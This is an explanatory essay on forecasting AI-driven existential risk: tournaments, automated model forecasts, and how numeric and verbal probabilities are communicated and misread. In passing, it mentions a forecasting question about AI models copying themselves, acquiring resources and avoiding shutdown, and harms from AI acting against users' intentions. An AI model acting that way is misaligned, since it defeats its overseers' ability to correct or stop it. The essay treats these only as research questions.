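Harford writes that Philip Tetlock's solution to vague predictions was to tie each one to an objective measure, then "set a deadline and wait". Waiting doesn't work for testing forecasts of extinction, so researchers have tried scoring something else.

#### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. For example, an organiser could ask two groups for the chance of a nuclear war by 2100, and pay members of each group according to how close they come to the other group's median. If members expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, their best way to predict its median is to work out the truth themselves. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

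The reasoning depends on two assumptions, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for AI. The first is that more effort brings people closer to the truth, which requires that there be useful evidence to find. The second is that people have no easier way to predict each other's answers than working out the truth. Once a tournament has published its median, later participants can start from that number. If two groups each say 3% because they expect the other to say 3%, everyone gets a perfect score whether the true risk is 0.01% or 60%.

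The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a version of this method. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The best predictors of others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Their accuracy could reflect better judgment, but people whose views are typical of a group may also find it easier to guess what the group thinks.

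#### Questions with earlier answers

Another approach is to ask the same people about events a few years away and check whether the more accurate forecasters agree about the distant risk. The tournament's 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts in particular risks, answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 that had resolved by 2025. Correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists.

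Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but made different mistakes. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. That result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of almost 4. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results gives about 65, but this is far too high because the results largely reflect the same surprise, that AI progressed faster than expected. The experts were further off on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI and worse on hydrogen because they expected faster change everywhere.

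Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. One reason was that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will have an excellent record until the first catastrophe, so its success is poor evidence about catastrophes.

Later evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts did. This is a reason to trust the experts more about how soon powerful systems will arrive, but a forecast of doom also depends on what happens afterwards. Nardo (2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*) argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them on technical questions, and did much worse on the politics and economics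 that increasingly shape how AI will go.

Researchers have therefore looked for early questions that bear more directly on the disagreement. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 AI experts and superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers should change people's estimates of AI risk. A good question needs both an uncertain answer and a large effect on those estimates. An interview with the Institute's research director, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), shows how hard such questions are to find. In a separate project, 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their estimates together. The best one was expected to close only about one point of a 25-point gap.

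One candidate question was whether independent testers would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk about tenfold. But they gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to leave their views almost unchanged. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and may be more informative.

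#### Smaller harms

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. It has AI models forecast harms of many sizes, some of them small enough to observe. According to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. Each week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The published forecast is the median of the four models' probabilities.

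The questions cover human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks, incidents in which AI systems act against their users' intentions, and the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Deadlines run from six months to 2100. A harm can reach each threshold through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage (for example, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage), so these figures are not forecasts of deaths alone.

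The models have good records on ordinary questions, and one matched superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that both human and AI forecasters have been weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026 they put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous mathematical questions) that year at only 5%. The four models at AIRO's launch came from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably learned from much of the same text, so they aren't four independent sources.

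Harford thinks AIRO's range of harms is useful because losses of money or of a smaller number of lives can be observed and might help us estimate larger risks. Astronomers similarly use the frequency of the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have recorded to estimate how often a much larger one should happen. This works because the same physical process produces small and large impacts.

AI disasters of different sizes may have different causes. If criminals cause most large cyber losses, good forecasts of those losses would be evidence about how criminals use AI, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

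## Stating the estimate in numbers, and how numbers are read

The audience for a forecast of extinction has no score to judge it by, only the number and what the forecaster says about it. If the forecaster leaves the number out, people supply their own. In October 2005 researchers asked public health experts and technology experts how likely bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people. Most of the health experts said about 10%, but the technology experts gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that the technology experts had seen how concerned the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. With an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, a 10% chance was enough to justify that concern.

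### How officials respond to numbers

Some intelligence officials have argued against giving leaders numbers, because a percentage could make a guess look rigorous and encourage rash action. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers. The officials read about risky operations, such as a hostage rescue in Syria, with the chances given either in words ("likely") or as percentages (65%).

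Of these officials, 199 read only the hostage case. Those who got percentages supported the raid less (4.5 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale) and were more inclined to wait for more information (4.1 against 3.1). The other 208 officials, who read three cases, also supported action less when they saw percentages, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Percentages had no consistent effect on how confident officials felt in their decisions. If anything, the percentages made officials more cautious. But the chances that the hostages were at the site were 50%, 65% or 80%, so this is little evidence of how an official would react to 99%.

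People had more trouble producing numbers than reading them. The 208 officials also estimated probabilities for 40 questions about foreign affairs. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 13% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, and were more overconfident. The gap shrank to 6% when Friedman and colleagues assumed that people had reserved the strongest phrases for more extreme probabilities.

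In a larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. Statements that the officials called 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Their biases were similar whether they used numbers or words, which suggests that the numbers aren't the main problem. Two minutes of training made them significantly less overconfident. These were quick survey answers rather than finished intelligence reports, so they are mainly evidence about intuition. An official who feels 99% sure after a briefing should treat that feeling as a first estimate, open to revision.

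### Percentages or "1 in X"

The form of a question can change the answer far more than training does. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, close to the answers of the experts and superforecasters.

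In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". They also saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

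The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that his team later removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest one left. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and taken whatever number seemed to mean that. Percentages could instead push estimates up, since a person who thinks in whole numbers from 1 to 99 can't express one in a million.

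Examples can also help. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't yet know whether such examples improve forecasts on average.

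When Karger spoke in 2024, nobody had tried the two formats on experts or superforecasters. The format should shift experts' answers less if they formed their views before the survey, but even a thousandfold shift would transform the debate. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years already ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

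When the probability of catastrophe is close to 100%, this effect can distort the stated chance of survival. Someone who says "99% doom" might write 100 when asked to complete "humanity has a 1-in-X chance of surviving", or might write a million because it sounds bleak enough. Forecasters should answer in both forms before publishing either, and work out what they believe if the two disagree. A comparison also helps the audience. A forecast of 99.999999% doom means humanity has a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving, which is a tenth of a random newborn's chance of becoming US president.

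### Zero, 50% and 100%

Some stated probabilities are more like expressions than literal estimates. According to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Avital Morris, people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. A person who rounds a tiny chance of survival down to zero will report a 100% chance of catastrophe without considering whether they are certain.

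Survey forms can also round answers. If a form accepts only whole percentages, 99.5% and 99.999999% both become 100%. This hardly changes a group's average probability, but it can ruin other ways of combining forecasts. If nine people say 90% and one says 100%, the average probability is 91%, but the average of their odds is infinite.

People who answer 50% may also mean "I have no idea". In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin reported studies that asked people for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Far too many people answered 50%. The excess disappeared when people chose from a scale with the possible answers marked on it, which suggests that many had been using "fifty-fifty" to express ignorance.

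Answers of 50% that mean "don't know" distort an average even when most of the group is nearly certain. If eight people put catastrophe at 99% and two say 50% because they don't know, the mean is about 89%, which none of the ten believes. An organiser can avoid this by offering "don't know" as a separate answer.

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared typed answers with visual scales. Both kinds of answer were related to people's actual health and behaviour, though the visual scales seemed slightly more accurate, and people liked a straight-line scale best. But an ordinary line is no use near certainty, because on a 10-centimetre line 99% is one millimetre from the end and 99.9% is a tenth of a millimetre from it. To separate them, the form would need to ask for the chance of survival, on a scale marked 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on.

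Readers also default to 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people an intelligence forecast and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. People were less likely to answer 50% when the forecast included numbers, such as "60% - 90%", than when it stated the probability only in words. Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

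### The last percentage point

People often treat the step from 99% to 100% as larger than other one-point steps. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the certainty effect. In a 1979 experiment, they offered participants a choice between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble lost more on average (3,200 pounds), but 92% chose it to avoid the certain loss.

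In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight people give to a probability when they choose between gambles. For losses it is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}, \qquad \delta = 0.69$$

For a 99% chance of loss, *p*^δ is 0.9931 and (1 − *p*)^δ is 0.0417. They add up to 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.9931 by 1.0508 gives a weight of about 0.945.

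| Chance of loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.454 |
| 51% | 0.460 |
| 99% | 0.945 |
| 99.9% | 0.988 |
| 99.999999% | 0.999996 |
| 100% | 1 |

Going from 99% to 100% adds 0.055 to the weight, nearly nine times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Someone who follows the formula gives a 1% chance of escaping the loss more than five times as much weight as its probability justifies. They might gamble on a desperate plan when 99% sure of disaster. They would also find a forecast of 100% much more alarming than one of 99%, which gives campaigners a motive to round up.

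The formula may not describe how people read forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students, who knew the exact chances and sums of money. A person who hears that AI will almost certainly kill everyone has no gamble to choose, and may doubt the number. The highest chance short of certainty in their gambles was 99%, so the weights for 99.9% and 99.999999% are extrapolations. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people may either exaggerate or ignore the difference between a very probable outcome and a certain one.

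At the other end of the scale, Morris lists it as an open question whether skilled forecasters can reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. The same doubt applies to 99.999% and 99.999999%. Until someone tests this, a speaker shouldn't count on an audience to notice an extra nine, and should say how many times smaller the extra nine makes the chance of survival.

### A likely disaster or a large one

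A percentage can also lead people to mistake how likely something is for how big it is. The best-known case is election forecasts. If a candidate in a two-way race is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. People who misread the 84% as a share of the vote will expect a landslide, although the forecast is for a close race.

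In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed people election forecasts, stated either as chances of winning or as shares of the vote. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain who would win, and many confused the two numbers. The researchers also ran a game in which voting cost money. Fewer people voted when the forecast gave one side a high chance of winning, but forecasts of vote share had no such effect.

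These experiments concerned elections, where a voter may stay home because the result looks settled, but people could easily confuse two percentages when they hear about catastrophes too. Someone who hears "99% doom" may think that 99% of people will die. A 99% chance of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity and a 10% chance of one that kills 99% have the same expected death toll, 9.9% of humanity, but they call for different preparations. Speakers should state the probability and the number of deaths separately rather than saying "99% doom".

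"One in 100 survive" is even more ambiguous. It could mean that humanity has one chance in 100 of surviving, or that 80 million people will certainly survive.

### The chance of death and the chance of survival

Even when the meaning is clear, people can react differently to a chance of dying than to the equivalent chance of living. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a 10% risk of death during or soon after the operation, while radiation carried no immediate risk of death. When the results were given as the number of patients who lived, 18% of people preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same results were given as the number who died. The wording affected doctors at least as much as the others.

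Wording seems to matter less when people only need to understand a forecast. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes weather experiments in which whether the wording was positive or negative mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision. For example, people made few errors about strong winds when the forecast gave the chance of wind above 20 knots. In related research, people understood probabilities better than frequencies, although earlier studies had suggested the opposite.

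"A 99% chance that AI kills everyone" stresses the danger, while "a 1% chance that people survive" draws attention to what might still be saved. A forecaster who gives only one chooses what to emphasize, so it's fairer to give both. The weather experiments suggest also giving the number that the reader's decision depends on. For example, someone planning a shelter needs to know the chance that it would save anyone.

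### Points, ranges and decimals

A range of probabilities can leave a decision-maker unsure how to use it, even though it looks more modest than a single number. In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing and even misleading. He reportedly decided to treat the matter as fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range can always be condensed into one clearer figure. If estimates of 40%, 60% and 95% deserved equal trust, that figure would be their average, 65%.

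A range of probabilities near 100% is easy to condense wrongly. If a forecaster thinks 99% and 99.999999% are equally likely to be the right estimate, the average of the two is about 99.5%, which leaves a 1 in 200 chance of survival. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 99% estimate. Averaging the number of nines (two and eight), or the equivalent 20 and 80 decibels, gives five nines, or 50 decibels. That is about 99.999%, which leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of survival and understates it by a factor of 500.

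Decimals also create false confidence. In experiments published in 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people judged speakers who gave more precise numbers to be more confident. An audience may therefore assume that a figure such as 99.9734% came from a model or a measurement, so a speaker who bases it on a hunch can mislead them without saying anything false.

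Near 100%, the decimals contain most of the information, so rounding every figure to a whole percentage would be too crude. It's better to count the significant figures in the chance left over. For 99.9734%, the remainder is 0.0266%, which has three significant figures and implies that the forecaster can distinguish 266 chances in a million from 267. For 99.97%, the remainder is 0.03%, which has one. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% leaves 0.000001%, which also has one, so it isn't too precise by this test. The problem is that it would take extremely strong evidence to justify it.

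Forecasters can sometimes make fairly fine distinctions between probabilities. Friedman and colleagues criticise the official US intelligence scale because it doesn't distinguish one chance in 20 from one in 100, even though research has found that foreign policy analysts can. So on ordinary political questions, the difference between 95% and 99% may well be meaningful. We would need separate evidence to show that anyone can make such fine distinctions about superintelligence.

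### What should come with the number

Readers need to know the basis for a number, and "high confidence" or "low confidence" is too vague to explain it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how responsive the estimate is to new information.

Friedman and Zeckhauser call evidence reliable to the extent that the estimate comes from facts about the case instead of the forecaster's starting assumptions. An estimate can be nearly certain without reliable evidence. In 2007 US analysts were virtually sure that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. But Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that he could find no other parts of the programme, and so had only low confidence in the conclusion. Bush's policy required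 an imminent threat before a pre-emptive attack, and he decided not to strike. Under standard decision theory, only the probability would matter. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that many people think a government shouldn't do harm without concrete evidence, just as a jury shouldn't convict someone merely because guilt seems likely.

The range of reasonable opinion is the set of estimates that the forecaster thinks a sensible person could reach from what is known now. It differs from reliability. Climate scientists, for example, can base their estimates on detailed simulations and still get substantially different results from different models. For a near-certain forecast, the range has to be narrow or very lopsided, for the same reason that the chance of a flawed argument has to be small. Someone who says 99% can give at most a 2% chance that the right estimate is 50%.

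Responsiveness is how much the estimate could change with further study, and it matters most to someone deciding whether to act now or wait. A forecaster at 99% can believe that learning of a successful method of controlling AI would lower the estimate to 50%, but can't consistently put the chance of learning of one above 2%. If the forecaster thinks that chance is 10%, then 99% is already too high.

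Audiences seem able to take in all three parts. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged risky decisions. In another, inexperienced people recruited online could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

A forecaster who holds an extreme view could state it like this: "If a company builds superintelligence before 2040 under today's laws, I think there is a 99% chance that AI kills more than half of all people by 2060, and a 1% chance (1 in 100) that it doesn't. I base this on arguments about how AI systems acquire goals, not on any measured rate, and I'd consider anything from 95% to 99.9% reasonable. A proven method of controlling such systems would lower my estimate to about 50%, but I think there is less than a 2% chance that anyone finds one in time."

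## Stating the estimate in words, and how words are read

Many speakers would replace the "99%" in such a statement with a verbal probability such as "almost certain". Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. In one sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that gave a probability used words. Words are easier to produce and don't suggest precision that the speaker lacks. They're also harder to check afterwards, which may suit a speaker who fears losing the audience's trust if an "almost certain" disaster doesn't happen.

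### The official scales

Sherman Kent, who helped found the US Central Intelligence Agency's Office of National Estimates, proposed an early scale in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). The essay opens with an officer pointing to a new airfield on a map and calling it "almost certainly" military. Kent wanted such phrases to have fixed odds, but an introduction to the CIA's archived copy says these efforts "did not prevail". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey in which readers broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed about much else.

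Intelligence agencies and scientific bodies have since adopted scales of their own. The main US one is in a directive called ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has another. Their top phrases compare as follows:

| Scale | Phrase | Probability | Log odds (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent (1964) | "almost certain" | 87–99% | 8 to 20 |
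| US intelligence (ICD 203) | "almost certainly" | 95–99% | 13 to 20 |
| UK Defence Intelligence (as of 2015) | "almost certain" | above 90% | above 9.5 |
| IPCC | "very likely" | above 90% | above 9.5 |
| IPCC | "extremely likely" | above 95% | above 13 |
| IPCC | "virtually certain" | above 99% | above 20 |

Most of these ranges overlap. An event with a 97% chance is "almost certain" on all three intelligence scales, and both "very likely" and "extremely likely" on the IPCC's. But the IPCC's "virtually certain" starts at 99%, while Kent, according to *Perception of Probability Words*, treated the phrase as a synonym for "almost certain", with a range of 87% to 99%.

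The IPCC's phrases overlap because each range runs to 100%, so anything "virtually certain" is also "very likely". But in the panel's 2001 report, "very likely" meant 90–99%. Many readers probably still understand it that way, since they'd expect a scientist who meant 99.9% to say "virtually certain".

ICD 203 has no phrase for a probability above 99%, so an analyst who agreed with Yudkowsky's 99.5% would have to understate it or use a number. "Virtually certain" covers 99.5%, but it also covers 99.999999%. On the decibel scale, the range from 99% to 99.999999% is longer than the range from 1% to 99%. Even a careful reader can't tell from "virtually certain" which part of that higher range the speaker meant.

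### What readers take "very likely" to mean

An official scale works only if readers know and use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. The phrases "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" appeared in one. The researchers had changed the phrases in four sentences to get equal numbers. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

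The volunteers were in four groups. The first saw only the sentences. The second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked. The third saw the official range beside the phrase in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range there, five percentage points wide for "very likely". Adding the numbers moved the typical reading towards the official meaning:

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, number in the sentence |
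|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| "Likely" | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| "Unlikely" | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| "Very unlikely" | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual readings varied widely around the medians. Volunteers read an IPCC statement that the Northern Hemisphere was "very likely" warmer in the second half of the 20th century than in any other 50-year period of the last 500 years. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%, though Budescu and colleagues found it hard to believe that the IPCC had meant one that low.

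Volunteers misread the more extreme phrases more often. Among those who could open the table, 42% gave a range for "more likely than not" that lay entirely within the official one, compared with 16% for "likely" and 6% for "very likely". This is partly because a range that starts at 90% is narrower than one that starts at 50%, so it is harder to stay within. Readers also have little room to err upward near the top of the scale, so their mistakes pull the average down.

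The very high readings of "very unlikely" may be partly due to how the sentences were worded. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", so some volunteers may have lost track of which outcome they were judging. The "very likely" sentences did not have this problem.

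#### "Virtually certain"

The Illinois experiment left out "virtually certain", and the evidence on how people read it is mostly indirect. *Perception of Probability Words* reports a 2019 internet survey, mainly of undergraduates, in which the median reading of "almost certain" was 95%. If people treat the two phrases as synonyms, as Kent did, many will take "virtually certain" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's 99%.

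Suppose three quarters of an audience correctly take "virtually certain" to mean 99%, and the rest take it to mean 70%. The average reading is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the event doesn't happen, eight times the 1% the speaker meant.

### Other countries and another scale

A larger study published in 2014 repeated the IPCC test with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences, either with a link to the table of definitions or with the official range beside each phrase. Their best estimates fell within the official range 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the range in the sentence. Participants given the link opened the table only about one time in eight. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, notes that people in many countries interpret phrases for high probabilities as lower than intended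 and phrases for low probabilities as higher. Agreement with the IPCC's meanings was higher in countries that were more worried about climate change, so vocabulary may not be the only cause of the misreading.

The IPCC's overlapping ranges could be part of the cause. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with ICD 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the phrases, another could click through to a table, a third could hover over a phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

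Wintle and colleagues measured how closely each reader's lowest-to-highest range matched the official one. They divided the part the two ranges shared by the total span they covered. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the people who could open the table did so, and those who did typically opened it for two of the eight statements.

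These percentages understate how well readers did. Someone who reads "very likely" as 85–90% is entirely within the official 80–95%, but scores only 33%. Readers' best estimates fell within the official range 59% of the time with words alone and 82% with brackets. Both figures are much higher than those in the IPCC studies, which suggests that separate ranges help, although the topics and the people also differed.

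The eight statements didn't include "almost certainly", so this experiment can't show how much brackets would help with that phrase. Participants did say what it meant to them on its own, and on average they put it lower than the official 95–99%. People therefore tend to read too low a probability into the ICD 203 phrase that a forecaster of catastrophe is most likely to borrow.

### Analysts and scientists

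Professionals who use these phrases at work don't agree on them either. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked about 30 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of 11 probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) fitted a list of phrases. The best fit for "almost certainly" averaged 83.5%, barely above the 82.9% for "very likely". About 25 British analysts did a similar task, and their averages were 88.6% for "almost certainly" and 82.9% for "very likely".

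As in Tetlock's study of political experts, the analysts answered in coarse steps, but rounding can't explain an average below 90%. Some analysts must have chosen much lower numbers. A few may have misunderstood the task, since the Canadians also rated "remote chance" as slightly more probable than "very unlikely".

Ho and colleagues point out that the US and UK scales gave different numbers for every phrase, despite the two countries' close alliance. The British analysts' readings of most phrases fitted the American scale better than their own. "Almost certainly" was an exception, because the UK range of above 90% included more of the analysts' answers than the American range of 95–99%.

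One remedy is to build the scale from what people already mean by the phrases. Ho and colleagues used the Canadians' answers to set new ranges, and 79% of the British analysts' readings fell within them, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the UK one. But this approach sacrifices precision. When they did the same for the IPCC's phrases, using answers from the American public, the range for "very likely" was 75–100%. Readers would understand that scale better, but a scientist who meant 95% could no longer use "very likely" to convey it.

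Training people in a scale may not be enough to make them read its phrases consistently. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases. When the context changed, their readings varied as much as other people's. There is less evidence about climate scientists, because the large studies of the IPCC's phrases tested the public.

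### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

A speaker can also describe a near-certain disaster by saying how unlikely survival is. "Survival is very unlikely" and "there is a very small chance of survival" could both mean 1%, but the first brings to mind reasons people would die, and the second brings to mind reasons some might live.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on this difference with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. They took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average. But when they had to choose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read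 "a small possibility".

The negative phrase also made scientists seem to disagree. Participants imagined a scientist on a television panel talking about a temperature rise of 3°C. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the rest of the panel, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it. In another experiment, participants read an IPCC statement about warming reaching 3°C and guessed how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average guess was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability".

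One likely reason is that people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. They also use it for outcomes outside the range of the evidence. When participants were asked to complete a sentence about which rise in sea level was "unlikely", 60% picked a value that none of the climate models on their graph had produced. Only 11% picked such a value when the phrase was "a small possibility".

Juanchich and colleagues therefore recommend positive phrases for low probabilities that scientists take seriously. In a computer game they cite, players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". But the wording made no difference to how worried people were about 3°C of warming, and it had little or no effect on perceived agreement when a projection was higher than participants already expected.

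These experiments tested probabilities of roughly 10–33%, so applying their results to a 1% chance of survival is a guess. If the effect holds there, "survival is very unlikely" would make a forecaster seem to disagree with other experts. That impression would be misleading if a panel of scientists had agreed on the forecast, but fair for someone who puts AI catastrophe at 99%, because few AI researchers go that high. "A very small chance of survival" is better for a speaker who wants people to look for ways to increase that chance.

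### The same phrase for a worse outcome

How people read a phrase also depends on how bad the outcome is, which psychologists call the severity effect. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) tested this effect on 152 science undergraduates in Boston. Half played a television forecaster who believed an event had a 10% chance of happening, and chose one of the IPCC's phrases to describe it. The other half played viewers who heard the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and chose a range of probabilities. The event was a hurricane striking the Boston area for some students and early snow flurries for others.

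The forecasters tended to use stronger phrases for the hurricane than for the snow, although both had a 10% chance. The viewers most often read the phrase as meaning 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

Patt and Schrag suggest that people expect speakers to exaggerate serious dangers and discount what they hear. In ordinary conversation the exaggeration and the discount roughly cancel out. An official scale stops the speaker from exaggerating, but readers who don't keep the definitions in mind still discount, so they underestimate the worst risks.

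A rival explanation is that readers consider how common such events usually are. People give a higher number to a "slight chance" of rain in London than in Madrid, because London is wetter. Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, so the same phrase would get a lower number for a hurricane even if nobody suspected exaggeration. The Boston experiment can't separate the two explanations, since students may have thought that hurricanes are rarer in Boston than early snow.

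In 1990, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton tried to separate the effect of a condition's severity from that of its base rate. They asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when describing, for example, a "slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer. At first, people gave lower numbers for more serious conditions. After learning that all the conditions were equally common, they gave higher numbers as severity increased, until the conditions became life-threatening and the numbers fell again. So base rates explain part of the effect of severity, but not all of it.

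The rise with severity fits a third explanation, that people lean towards the possibility that would be worse to overlook. Missing a cancer is worse than worrying about one that isn't there, so a cautious patient reads "slight chance" as a slightly higher probability. In 2011 experiments on environmental risks, Adam Harris and Adam Corner also found higher readings for severe outcomes, the opposite of the result in Boston.

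All these experiments used phrases for fairly low probabilities, so none tested "almost certain" extinction. Readers would take that phrase to mean a lower probability if they discounted it for exaggeration or considered that humanity has never died out before. Caution could make them take it to mean a higher one, but there isn't much room above "almost certain". So people probably read the phrase as weaker when it describes extinction than when it describes rain.

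### Putting the number beside the phrase

In five studies, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning better when the sentence included a number. The table gives the share of readers' best estimates that fell within the official range. The 2012 figures come from another test of the IPCC's phrases, which Wintle and colleagues summarise.

| Scale and participants | No number in the sentence | Number in the sentence |
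|---|---|---|
| IPCC, Illinois (2009) | 47% | 59% |
| IPCC, another test (2012) | 19–21% | 30% |
| IPCC, 24 countries (2014) | 27% | 40% |
| ICD 203, mostly Australia (2019) | 59% | 82% |
| NATO, US and Canada (2021) | 40% | 69% |

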